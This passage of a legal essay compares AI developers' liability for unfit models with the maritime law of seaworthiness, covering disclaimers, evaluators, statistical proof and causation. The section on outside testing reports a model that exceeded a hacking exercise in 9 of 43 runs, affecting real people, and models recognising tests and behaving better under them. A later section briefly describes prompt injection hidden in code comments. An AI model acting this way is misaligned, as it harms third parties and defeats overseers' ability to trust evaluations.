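For sales of goods in the United States, section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code makes implied warranties fairly easy to exclude. A written exclusion of merchantability must be conspicuous and use that word, and an exclusion of fitness for a particular purpose must be written and conspicuous. A phrase such as "as is" usually excludes both. Anthropic tells consumers it is using "ALL CAPS to explain this, to make sure that you see it". Section 2-719 lets the parties exclude consequential losses unless the exclusion is unconscionable, which courts seldom find when a business's loss is purely financial. The code-review customer would probably lose on both points.

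American consumers have somewhat more protection. Fortnow and Kim note that a seller must make a disclaimer of implied warranties available before the sale. The federal Magnuson–Moss Warranty Act also stops a supplier that gives a written warranty on a consumer product from disclaiming the implied ones. But a supplier can keep its right to disclaim them by giving no written warranty.

In the UK, a business that buys on a supplier's written standard terms can challenge an exclusion of liability under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, and the supplier must then prove that the exclusion is reasonable. In the *St Albans* case about the council's tax software, the supplier had capped its liability at £100,000 and the council lost about £1.3 million. The courts refused to enforce the cap, partly because the supplier was in a much stronger bargaining position and could not justify the figure.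 In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), a company claimed about £5.5 million over a failed computer system that had cost it about £105,000. The Court of Appeal enforced a clause that capped the supplier's liability at the system's price, because both companies were experienced, they had negotiated, and the customer used similar exclusions in its own contracts.

EM Law adds that a specific disclaimer is safer than a general one. If a customer has agreed in the contract that some outputs will be wrong, a court might not let it complain about them later. The Act usually would not help a British business that had signed OpenAI's or Anthropic's standard terms, because both choose Irish law for customers in the UK. Consumers are better protected, because no disclaimer can remove their rights under the Consumer Rights Act.

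### Documents that protect the developer

Some legislators would protect developers by statute in return for disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It covers AI products that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients. A developer would be immune from civil liability for model errors that harm those clients if it had published a model card (a shorter relative of the system card) and the model's design specification, and had told professionals about the model's known limitations. The developer would also have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a material new failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness or fraud. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse unless this Congress passes it.

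The reasoning behind the RISE Act is that a doctor who knows a tool's weaknesses is in the best position to catch its mistakes, and the doctor would remain liable for malpractice. This works well for weaknesses that the developer has found and described, but badly for the blind spot, which the developer would have honestly left out of the documents and the doctor would have no reason to look for. A careful doctor would then not be liable either, and the patient would bear the loss. A developer that honestly published a wrong miss rate would be in breach of an express warranty, but under the RISE Act, publishing the document that contained the figure would help protect the developer.

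The code-review customer would probably fall outside the bill, since software engineers usually do not need a licence to practise. The Illinois design requirements bill is broader but milder, because publishing a data sheet would only create a presumption that the product was not defective. Another Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from claims over catastrophes if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the catastrophe intentionally or recklessly.

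### Terms nobody reads and people who never agreed

Easterbrook's argument about competition depends on some customers comparing terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence. The terms also vary little. ConductAtlas (2026), in *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements*, counts similar clauses on 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks. This could mean that customers prefer lower prices to warranties, but one would also expect it if hardly anyone read the terms.

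Fortnow and Kim would not treat the standard terms of AI products as contracts. They would enforce the parts that license the product and govern its use, and leave the rest to the ordinary law of sales and torts. Their evidence mostly concerns consumers, and the proposal is hard to defend when a bank's lawyers have negotiated every clause. Stanford Law School's article on disclaimers proposes requiring developers to give warranties consistent with principles such as accuracy, reliability and objectivity. A customer could do little with a warranty of objectivity unless someone first decided how to measure objectivity.

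The price argument has a more basic weakness, even for large businesses. A price can reflect a risk only if the buyer has some idea how big the risk is, and the developer has most of the evidence about that. If a developer knows its model misses 5% of listed flaws but lets customers believe it misses 2%, the customers will pay too much and check too little.

People outside the contract never agreed to its cap and disclaimer, so those terms should not limit their claims. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a case over a data breach at the hotel company Marriott. A federal judge found that Accenture, which ran Marriott's information technology, owed the hotel's customers its own duty to prevent a breach, largely because it was so closely involved in maintaining the compromised systems. A developer that sells access to a model online is much further removed from its customers'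 users, so the case only modestly helps people whose records the attacker stole.

A contract can still determine who ultimately pays an outsider's claim. Under the May 2025 agreement, a business must reimburse OpenAI for third-party claims related to the business's own applications or to the model's output. If the code-review developer used the same clause and was sued by the people whose records were stolen, it could try to recover the money from the customer that had relied on the faulty report. Anthropic's equivalent clause is narrower and covers claims about the customer's inputs or the customer's breaches of the usage rules. In 2020 the European Parliament called for a ban on clauses that exclude liability for AI, even between businesses, but the EU has not adopted a general ban.

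### A warranty against known hidden defects

The American Law Institute proposed a much smaller limit on freedom of contract in its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* (2010). Under section 3.05(b), anyone who supplies software for payment warrants that it contains "no material hidden defects of which the transferor was aware" at the time of the transfer. The supplier cannot exclude this warranty, and it benefits everyone in the normal chain of distribution, including a customer who bought through a deployer. The Principles also cover access to software, so their coverage would not depend on whether a model was downloaded or hosted. But they are recommendations to courts, and few appear to have relied on them.

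This warranty has little in common with the shipowner's. The owners of the Caledonia would have owed nothing under it, because they did not know about the cracked shaft. Likewise, the code-review developer would owe nothing for a blind spot it had not noticed. But if one of its engineers had measured a 5% miss rate on customers' code and the developer had kept quiet, an "as is" clause would not protect it. The developer could avoid liability by properly disclosing the defect to customers, since it would then no longer be hidden.

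In 2009 Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which rarely agreed about software, jointly asked the American Law Institute to delay approving its Principles of the Law of Software Contracts. They objected in particular to a warranty, which sellers could not disclaim, that software had no material hidden defects known to the seller. They had a point about uncertainty. Software companies release products with long lists of known bugs, and a court would have to decide afterwards which were material. AI developers know of even more ways in which their models fail, and a 200-page system card may disclose a weakness that the affected customer never notices.

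The rule might also encourage developers not to look for defects. Marine insurance has dealt with a similar problem in time policies, which cover a ship for a set period and under which unseaworthiness matters only if the owner knew of it. English courts treat an owner as knowing if he suspected the ship was unfit and deliberately avoided finding out. A court could apply the same test to a developer whose staff suspected a blind spot and cancelled the tests that would have confirmed it. The test would not cover a developer that had never tested enough to become suspicious.

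With that addition, the rule seems a sensible minimum. People who want a no-fault warranty would consider it far too weak but have no reason to reject it as a start. Those who would hold developers only to their statements should accept it too, because selling a tool with a favourable figure while hiding a worse one is close to making a false statement. Those who would leave fitness to the contract arguably need the rule most, because their case depends on customers knowing roughly what risk they accept.

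They would still have to agree on whether a liability cap applies, because a warranty that nobody can disclaim is worth little to this customer if it yields only a year's fees. California law, which governs both companies' standard terms for American customers, partly answers this. Section 1668 of its Civil Code forbids contracts that exempt people from liability for their own fraud or wilful injury to others, and the state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that contracts also cannot cap damages for wilful injury. But the court left businesses free to limit what they owe for a pure breach of contract. A customer who could prove that the developer knew of the defect, but not that it committed fraud, might therefore win its claim and still recover no more than the cap.

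## Whether a model's fitness can be tested and proved

Any dispute over whether a model was fit will depend on evidence of its condition at release. Checking a model before release is a different task from proving, after someone has lost money, that it was unfit. Opponents of a fitness warranty often argue that nobody can honestly promise a general-purpose model is fit, because nobody can check one thoroughly.

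A strict warranty works only if a court can establish the facts after a loss, but the person who gives it need not have known them. The owners of the Glenfruin had no way of finding the flaw in their weld before the ship sailed, yet they had to pay because it was found afterwards.

Being able to test a model before release matters for other reasons. A court applying a duty of reasonable care has to decide what a careful developer would have looked for, which it can hardly do if nobody knows how to look. A developer giving a warranty has to price a risk it cannot see. A Victorian shipowner could not look inside a weld either, but he could learn from other owners' voyages roughly how often shafts broke. A developer has no such record for a new model, so it may charge far too much or far too little for the warranty.

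### How surveyors check ships

Classification societies inspect most merchant ships. A society publishes technical rules for hulls, machinery and electrical systems, sends surveyors to examine the ship during construction and at intervals afterwards, and issues a certificate of class if the ship meets the rules. Shipowners pay for the inspections, and insurers and charterers commonly insist on the certificate. The twelve members of the societies' international association class over 90% of the world's merchant tonnage, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025).

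The most thorough inspection is the class renewal survey, normally held every five years. *Seaworthiness and Autonomous Ships* (So and Sooksripaisarnkit, 2021) quotes the association's account of it. Surveyors examine the hull in the water and usually out of it, measure the steel's thickness with ultrasound where the rules require it, and watch equipment tests. They look for corrosion, deformation and fractures.

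A certificate of class is good evidence that the ship met the society's rules when a surveyor last inspected it. It does not prove that the ship is seaworthy, which also depends on the cargo, the voyage, the charts and the crew. The Libra could have had a perfect certificate and still been unfit to leave Xiamen with a bad passage plan.

Experienced examiners can also disagree. In *Svendsen v. Stursberg and Others* (1887), charterers refused to load a ship they had hired, and the ship's side sued them. Four agents of various underwriters had inspected the ship and judged it unseaworthy. The agent of the Norwegian underwriters and the ship's own agent, an experienced shipmaster, thought it was sound. Dry-docking the ship would have exposed its bottom and settled the argument, but the owner did not do so, and the only reason anyone suggested was the expense. Although the ship later performed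 well, Judge Benedict, in the federal court for eastern New York, dismissed the claim. He said the issue was whether the ship's condition justified competent people in believing it unfit, and that its later success did not settle this.

Benedict relied on an earlier decision that treated the warranty as a promise that impartial and experienced men would approve the ship. Taken literally, that definition is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's ruling eight years later against the owners of the Caledonia, since no examiner could have found the weakness in the ship's shaft. It makes more sense as a rule about when a charterer may refuse a ship before the voyage. The charterer has to decide on the evidence available at the quay, and an owner who will not pay for the decisive test can hardly complain if the charterer assumes the worst.

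Benedict was also right to give little weight to how the ship performed later. A ship with a one in ten chance of sinking will usually arrive, so a safe passage is weak evidence that it was fit to leave. A year without incident is also weak evidence that the code-review model is fit if no one's code contained the type of flaw it misses. Suppose independent testers reported signs of a blind spot before the customer started using the model, and the developer refused to run the few dozen test cases that would show whether it existed. Under Benedict's approach, the customer could withdraw from the contract without proving that it did.

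### The loose wire on the Dali

On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost electrical power twice while leaving Baltimore, then struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed, killing six highway workers. The NTSB's *Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts* (2025) traces the accident to a single signal wire. When the ship was built, somebody had placed a label sleeve too far along the wire's end, so the wire never went fully into its terminal, though its tip could still touch the metal and carry current.

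The crew had finished inspecting the switchboard three days earlier. But the loose wire was at one of thousands of terminals on the ship, and the instructions did not explain how to check such a connection. Checking every terminal by hand would have meant switching off the power and could have loosened other delicate wires. The NTSB concluded that an infrared camera might have found the fault, because a poor connection runs warmer than a good one. Many ships already used such cameras, though no rule required them. A court applying a duty of due diligence would have to decide whether a careful operator would have used one, while a court applying the old warranty would need to decide only whether the loose wire made the ship unfit.

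A second weakness met the classification standards of the time. The builder had set the main engine to shut down automatically if its cooling water lost pressure, and this left the Dali without propulsion as it approached the bridge. The crew had also been supplying two generators with fuel from a flushing pump that could not restart by itself after a power cut, which caused the second blackout. The ship's classification society, ClassNK, told investigators that it would not have accepted this arrangement. The operator's managers inspected the ship twice a year for a week or longer but did not know about it.

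The investigation was much more successful than the inspections. Burn marks and scrapes on the metal showed that the wire had backed out of its terminal. Investigators could not tell whether this had happened before or during the blackout, but the connection had been bad since the shipyard, so the uncertainty would probably not defeat a claim that the ship was unseaworthy when it sailed. They could identify only a likely cause for the delay in the emergency generator, which took 70 seconds to supply power when the regulations allow 45, because it started on time in every later test. Some faults in AI models will be just as hard to reproduce.

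The Dali's owners and operators sued its builder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, in the United States over losses linked to the wire. The Maritime Executive's *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere* reports that Hyundai won a ruling against them in August 2026.

### Whether surveyors pay for their mistakes

ClassNK (Nippon Kaiji Kyokai) was also the defendant in the leading English case on surveyors, *The Nicholas H* (1995). A loaded cargo ship had anchored off Puerto Rico after its hull cracked. The society's surveyor first called for permanent repairs, which would have required a dry dock, but accepted temporary welding after the owner objected. The welds failed soon after the ship sailed, and it sank with a cargo worth about $6 million. The law limited the shipowner's liability according to the ship's size, so the cargo owners got $500,000 from the shipowner and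 sued the society for the rest.

The House of Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless and still held, by four to one, that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care. Lord Steyn reasoned that the Hague Rules had already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners. He thought that making societies liable would add another layer of insurance, which shipowners would pay for, and might make surveyors defensive about work that protects everyone at sea. Lord Lloyd dissented because he saw an ordinary case of carelessness that had destroyed somebody's property.

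A shipowner also lost when it sued its own classification society over the sinking of a cruise ship, in the American appeal *Sundance Cruises v American Bureau of Shipping* (1993). The society had charged about $85,000, and the owner claimed $264 million. The court took the difference as strong evidence that the society had never agreed to bear such a risk. French courts, however, convicted the Italian society RINA over its certification of the tanker Erika, which broke up off Brittany in 1999.

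Steyn's main reason fits AI badly. The cargo owners had a claim against the shipowner under an international scheme that governments had negotiated, whereas the code-review customer may have a claim worth only a year's fees under terms the developer wrote. If evaluators of AI models were also immune, the customer would have no one else to claim against. But the argument about fees in *Sundance* applies strongly to a small nonprofit evaluator, which could never pay the losses of a popular model's customers. A sensible compromise might make evaluators liable for careless reports up to an amount they can insure, and leave the developer liable for the rest.

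### Outside evaluators of AI

Frontier developers have begun to let outsiders inspect their work more closely. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the developer. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that six METR researchers have company laptops and office space. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance.

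METR had much less access in a review shortly before. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of its August report, like a ship surveyor who has only the owner's description of the hull. Anthropic had the right to block publication of the review, though it removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the company was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave less credit to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

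Even with more access, METR did not fully agree with Anthropic. For its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a private version of the report and extensive other data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Both reviews were about catastrophes, so neither would help the code-review customer. Nobody seems to issue anything like a ship's certificate of class to show that a general-purpose model is fit for its declared purpose. Evaluators also lack a shared rulebook like the one that lets any qualified surveyor check another's conclusion about a steel plate.

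*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a rulebook would be hard to write. Traditional safety engineers start with a precise specification, list the ways a system can fail, and expect the same input to produce the same output. AI developers discover much of what a model can do after they have trained it, and often have to evaluate it without an agreed right answer. They may then be able to show only that it is no worse than whatever people used before, which may never have passed a proper test. The code reviewer's testers avoid this difficulty because they know which flaws are in the test cases. Testers have no such answer key for a model that gives business advice, so a warranty of its fitness would be much harder to test or enforce.

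Outside testing can still find serious problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute gave to Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models were off. Because the result applies to those conditions, a customer of the safeguarded version could not treat 9 in 43 as its failure rate.

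Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Developers' system cards have also reported signs that models recognise some tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. A hull has the same thickness in dry dock as at sea, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If it behaves better, its score will be too favourable, and adding more tests that are equally recognisable will not correct it.

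### Single scores and repeated runs

A model can score high on single attempts and still be quite inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When they had to be right across repeated attempts and all four variants, those five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them reached 92.4%.

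Those figures do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which a code reviewer hardly needs. The gap between single and consistent accuracy is more relevant, because a customer that scans every new version of its application relies on the tool repeatedly.

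A score from a single run can also hide differences between models. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol on 25 engineering problems. On the first run, their scores had overlapping margins of error. On repeated runs, Astra solved all 25 problems every time, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs. A buyer who saw only the first scores could not have been sure the models differed.

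A miss rate measured on one attempt per test case can be a fair average, but a customer can't decide from it alone whether to run the model twice. If a model with a 2% miss rate misses flaws at random, two runs will both miss a given flaw only 4 times in 10,000. If it always misses the same flaws, the second run is a waste of money. A developer could easily publish both the average and the share of flaws that the model misses every time.

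### What six misses in 500 can prove

The code-review developer's six misses in 500 test cases are not enough to establish, with 95% confidence, that the model's miss rate is within the promised 2%. A model with a true miss rate of exactly 2% would miss six or fewer in about 13% of such tests, so the developer could have been lucky. Statisticians usually report an upper bound, which is roughly the highest true rate still reasonably consistent with the result. Here the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 2.4%, which is above the promised 2%.

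More testing could have supported the 2% figure without much expense. If the model had missed flaws at the same rate in a test twice as large, it would have missed 12 in 1,000 cases, and the upper bound would have fallen to about 1.9%. With only 500 cases, the developer could have supported the 2% figure if the model had missed no more than four.

Showing that failures are rare takes far larger tests. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. Pieces Technologies advertised a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 for its hospital software. To show this, it would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, and somebody would have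 had to check each one against the patient's record.

This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Five hundred cases that are minor variations on 50 flaws provide much less evidence than 500 cases that each contain a different flaw. If the cases come from textbooks and customers' code is messier, the bound applies only to textbook flaws, however many the developer tests.

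A random sample is also a poor way to find a blind spot. If the blind spot covers 1 in 200 listed flaws, 500 random cases will contain two or three of them on average, and about 8% of such samples will contain none. Two or three misses would be easy to overlook. If the list has 25 types of flaw, the developer could instead use its 500 cases to test 20 of each, which would make it obvious if the model nearly always missed one type. But a weakness may follow a pattern that the developer has not thought to list, such as code written with one unusual framework, and this method cannot target it.

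A civil court decides what is more likely than not and would not insist on 95% confidence. On this test alone, the true rate is probably below 2%. If every possible rate had seemed equally plausible before the test, there would be about a 13% chance that the true rate is above 2%. A court could therefore find the developer's claim probably true even if a statistician said the developer had not established it. On this evidence, the developer would win even if it had to prove the model's fitness. The result would change if the customer showed that the test cases were unrealistically easy.

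### Proving unfitness after a loss

One missed flaw does not breach a promise of a 2% miss rate, so the customer has to measure the rate by running the released model on new cases. If the true rate is 5%, the customer should find about 25 misses in 500 cases. That gives a 95% lower bound of about 3.5%, which is strong evidence of a breach. If the true rate is 3%, the customer should find about 15 misses in 500, and the lower bound would be just under 2%. A court might well accept that as enough, but the customer would need about 1,000 cases to show a breach with 95% confidence.

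Models are in some ways better evidence than ships. The Rover's crew wore away the broken surfaces that the experts needed to see, but the numbers that make up a model do not wear out. A developer can keep an exact copy, and experts for both sides can run it thousands of times. However, customers who use a model online depend on the developer to keep that copy. If the developer withdraws the model and deletes its copy after a claim, a court could draw an inference against the developer, as the court did over the missing temperature log in *The Southwark*.

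The customer can also rerun the model on its own application with the same settings and instructions. If the model misses the flaw in every one of 100 runs, it has a lasting weakness, like the violent crewman who made a ship unseaworthy in *Boudoin*. If it catches the flaw 97 times, the original miss was more like the winch operator's single mistake in *Usner*. Repeatable failures seem to be common even in strong models. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test that asks models about satellite images, ran 226 questions three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 got 20 questions wrong in every run and another 13 wrong in only one or two. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker performer, got 100 questions right in some runs and wrong in others, so a single rerun could easily mislead someone investigating one of its mistakes.

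A repeated miss on one application does not prove that the model as a whole was unfit, because even a good tool misses certain flaws every time. But the repeated miss does give the customer a reason to test the model on similar flaws and find out how wide the weakness is.

### What autonomous ships add

Lawyers have begun to apply seaworthiness to software-controlled ships. In a 2021 article, So and Sooksripaisarnkit point out that class surveys cover what is on board, so they can miss the computers on shore that operate a remotely controlled ship. Surveyors would also need training in information technology and cybersecurity. Some classification societies were developing tests for automated systems at the time, but there was no common standard.

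The article identifies a deeper problem with ships controlled entirely by artificial intelligence. People can observe the system's inputs and outputs but cannot follow its reasoning, so the article concludes that no one can evaluate whether the algorithms are fit for the voyage. It proposes that judges examine the algorithms and that the law require developers to make them transparent and explainable.

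A court can judge fitness from behaviour, so that conclusion seems too pessimistic. In *Klein*, the House of Lords was willing to presume that a ship was unfit from facts such as an early breakdown, without a full explanation of the cause. If a navigation system steered onto a charted shoal in 40 of 100 realistic simulations, a judge could find the ship unseaworthy without reading the system's code. An explanation of the failure would help much more under a rule based on care, where the court must decide whether somebody should have noticed the problem. It would also help to show whether a repair had worked.

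Fitness is harder to prove when software changes at sea. In *Seaworthiness and Autonomous Vessels*, Cain and Orford (2021) apply the owner's duties to navigation systems and note that an owner may have to show that it had installed every necessary update. If a system continues to learn on board, its condition at any one time "may not be readily discernable", and a court would struggle to reconstruct what the owner had sent to sea. The code-review model is easier to judge if the developer keeps an exact copy of the version the customer used.

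Sir Nigel Teare has also considered a ship that sails with a bad passage plan because software its owner bought was defective. Splash247 reports that he agrees with another judge, Sir Richard Aikens, that the owner would not have breached its duty of due diligence, because the defect arose before the ship came within the owner's "orbit". This reasoning may help a deployer that buys access to a model, but it could not help the developer, because the defect would have arisen in the developer's own hands. Teare also expects that software engineers may become important expert witnesses in such cases, alongside the former masters and marine engineers who give evidence now.

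### Whether a fit model would have caught the flaw

A customer who proves that the miss rate was above 2% must still show that the breach caused its loss. At a true rate of 5%, the excess over 2% accounts for 60% of the misses, but at 3% it accounts for only a third.

Courts have used the same reasoning about medicines. In *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002), women claimed that newer contraceptive pills had given them blood clots. The English judge found that the newer pills probably raised the risk by about 70% compared with older ones. That was less than the doubling needed to make the newer pill the probable cause of any one woman's clot, so the claims failed. The code-review customer faces the same threshold, so it needs a true miss rate above 4%.

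The figures of 60% and a third assume that a model which kept the promise would have caught everything the actual model caught, which is the assumption least favourable to the customer. If the two models' misses were unrelated, the compliant model would have caught 98% of the flaws the actual one missed, whether the actual model's miss rate was 3% or 5%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because some flaws are hard for any tool to find. The customer could get more direct evidence by taking a comparable model that does meet the 2% limit and running it on the original application. If that model finds the flaw every time, the result would support the customer's case much better than a ratio does.

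The calculation also depends on the missed flaw being typical of the listed flaws. Suppose instead that it belongs to the blind spot, where the model misses 95% of flaws and a fit model would miss 2%. The unfitness then accounts for 93 of every 95 misses, which leaves little doubt about causation. This is one reason a claim that the model was unfit for a particular type of flaw may be easier to win than a claim about its average performance.

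The customer found 25 misses in 500 cases, so its best estimate of the true miss rate is 5%, but any rate from about 3.5% to 7% would be reasonably consistent with that result. The share of misses due to the breach could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 71%. More test cases would narrow that range, and for a claim of $4 million they would probably be worth paying for.

Testing the model cannot establish whether the customer would have fixed the flaw in time, or whether the attacker would have got in some other way.

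Requiring each customer to prove that the breach more likely than not caused its loss produces odd results across a large group. Suppose 90 customers suffer identical losses from missed flaws. At a true miss rate of 3%, about 30 of the losses result from the breach, but no customer can show that its loss is probably one of them, so the developer pays nothing. At 5%, about 54 result from the breach, and the developer pays for all 90.

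If each customer recovered a share of its loss, the developer's payments would more closely match the harm it caused. At a true rate of 3%, the code-review customer would recover a third of its $4 million, or about $1.3 million. English courts sometimes award damages for a lost chance. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a contestant recovered damages for her lost chance of winning after the organiser wrongly kept her out of the final selection. It is uncertain whether the courts would also award damages for the lost chance that a better model would have caught the flaw.

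## What the voyage would be: declared purpose, time of release and later changes

A court can conclude little from a model's miss rate until it knows what work the model had to be fit for, and on what date. In shipping, the contract usually settles both. The Caledonia's owners knew that they were taking cattle from Boston to Deptford in June, and their warranty applied on the day the ship left. An AI developer often does not know what its customers want a model for, and may keep changing the model while they use it.

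### Narrow purposes and general assistants

The code-review model's declared purpose, "finding security flaws in web applications", is narrow enough to serve as a voyage. A court can infer from it roughly what the model will have to handle, such as common programming languages, outdated libraries and large, badly written projects with several authors. A careful developer can build test cases for all of these.

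A general assistant is more like a ship whose charterer chooses the cargo. Carey (2026), in *Carriage of Goods and Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, quotes *Stanton v Richardson* (1872), in which a charterer could load any of several goods and chose wet sugar. The ship's pumps could not clear the molasses that drained from the bags. The court treated wet sugar as a "reasonable cargo" and held the ship unfit to carry it. An owner who offered a choice of cargoes therefore had to supply a ship fit for whichever one the charterer reasonably picked.

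A developer could owe a similar warranty for each use it names. If it advertised an assistant for coding and healthcare, a court could judge the model by the standards of each field, but would have no promise about tax returns to enforce. The comparison fails when the developer names no specific use, because a phrase such as "everyday work" gives a court almost no standard to apply.

### When nobody has stated a purpose

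The U.S. Senate's AI LEAD Act would infer a purpose from the target market and manner of distribution. This works when distribution is selective. A model sold only through hospital suppliers, for example, is presumably meant for hospitals. For an app that anyone can download, the court would probably conclude again that the purpose is everyday work.

The EU's AI Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, technical documents, advertising and sales statements. A developer that advertises its system to banks would therefore struggle to argue that use by banks was unintended just because the manual doesn't mention them.

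The Act treats general-purpose models separately because they can do many tasks. Their developers must tell the businesses that build on them which tasks the models are meant for and what their limits are. The rules for high-risk uses apply to finished systems. A business that uses a general-purpose system to screen job applicants, which is a high-risk use, becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties.

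These duties are owed to regulators and give a disappointed customer no warranty. Still, it seems right that whoever chooses a model's use should answer for that choice. However, a business can test whether a model is suitable for screening applicants but usually can't repair a weakness in its weights. The developer should at least answer for what it told the business about the model.

### Attackers, misuse and ordinary perils

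A seaworthy ship is fit for the ordinary perils of its voyage. The code-review customer lost its money to a criminal, but people buy tools that find security flaws to protect themselves from criminals. The developer therefore could not call the break-in an extraordinary peril.

An attack on the model itself is a harder case. Somebody might use prompt injection, such as hiding an instruction in a code comment to make the model skip a file. A tool that reads code from strangers will encounter this regularly, so it should resist the known versions. The developer has a better excuse if the model fails against a technique that nobody had seen before the model's release.

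Carey takes a similar view of ships operated remotely from a centre on shore, where the owner's duty would extend to protecting the centre against cyber-attack and keeping backup systems. Such attacks are a known risk. One in 2017 shut down the shipping company Maersk's operations for ten days and cost it an estimated $250–300 million. The Hague Rules, which require only due diligence, excuse carriers for acts of war and of public enemies. But Hamblen confirms that a carrier cannot use those excuses if the loss resulted from its own failure to take care to make the ship seaworthy. By the same reasoning, a developer whose unfit safeguards let an attacker in should not escape liability by blaming the attacker.

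The AI LEAD Act's strict liability for dangerous defects would apply even when people misuse a product, if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would have courts consider whether safeguards were reasonably robust against foreseeable jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). These rules make most sense as protection for the people the misuse hurts. A merchant who hides explosives in a crate cannot complain that the ship was not built to carry them, and a customer who deliberately defeats a model's safeguards has a similarly poor claim that the model was unfit.

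### Why the shipowner's promise stopped at departure

The common-law warranty takes effect "at the time of sailing, and at the time of sailing alone" (Mr Justice Channell, quoted in Matcham (2018), *Can an Autonomous Vessel Determine its Own Seaworthiness?*). The duty of due diligence under the Hague Rules starts a little earlier and runs from at least the beginning of loading until the ship leaves.

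In *Maxine Footwear* (1959), a crew used an acetylene torch to thaw frozen pipes after loading had begun. The ship caught fire and the crew had to scuttle it. The carrier was liable because the ship was still in port. Hamblen says the carrier would probably have had a defence if the crew had made the same mistake at sea.

At a conference in 1921, the drafters of the Hague Rules considered a duty to keep the ship seaworthy throughout the voyage. Sir Norman Hill, who represented British shipowners, asked them to imagine a pilot who negligently runs a ship onto rocks and tears a hole in it. The hole would make the ship unseaworthy, so an owner with an absolute duty would have to pay for the pilot's mistake, even though the draft excused owners for negligent navigation. Hill said this would make most of the exceptions "quite valueless", and the chairman agreed that the draft was not meant to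 do this.

Later writers tend to give a different reason, that owners lost control of their ships once they sailed. *Enhancing of Carriers Liabilities in the Rotterdam Rules* quotes a description of this as an "anachronistic assumption". The assumption may well have influenced the drafters, but Hill's argument does not depend on it. He wanted to protect an exception for the crew's mistakes, which would have been just as valuable to an owner who could contact the ship by satellite. No statute gives AI developers a general excuse for their engineers' mistakes in running a model, so Hill's argument is no reason to end their duty at release.

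### The continuing duty in the Rotterdam Rules

The Rotterdam Rules, a United Nations convention adopted in 2008, would require a carrier to use due diligence to "make and keep the ship seaworthy" before and during the voyage. They would also remove the excuse for negligent navigation, according to the shipowners' insurer Steamship Mutual. That would resolve Hill's difficulty. The convention needs 20 ratifications to take effect, and Carey wrote in 2026 that it had failed to replace the Hague regime.

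Governments disagreed about the longer duty. In the *Summary record of the 868th meeting* (2008) of UNCITRAL, the UN commission that prepared the convention, Greece's delegate objected that it would shift risk onto carriers, while Switzerland's called it an important improvement. Argentina's delegate wanted carriers to be liable whenever a ship did not stay seaworthy, even if they had been careful. The commission kept the due diligence standard. The duty therefore lasts longer than the old warranty but is less strict. Under it, the owner of the Glenfruin would have had a defence because the ship's bad weld could not have been discovered.

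The burden of proof shifts between the carrier and the claimant. When a carrier relies on one of the listed excuses, such as a peril of the sea, the claimant can respond by proving that unseaworthiness probably caused the loss. According to Comité Maritime International's *Questions and Answers on The Rotterdam Rules* (2012), the carrier can still avoid liability by proving that unseaworthiness did not cause the loss or that the carrier had exercised due diligence.

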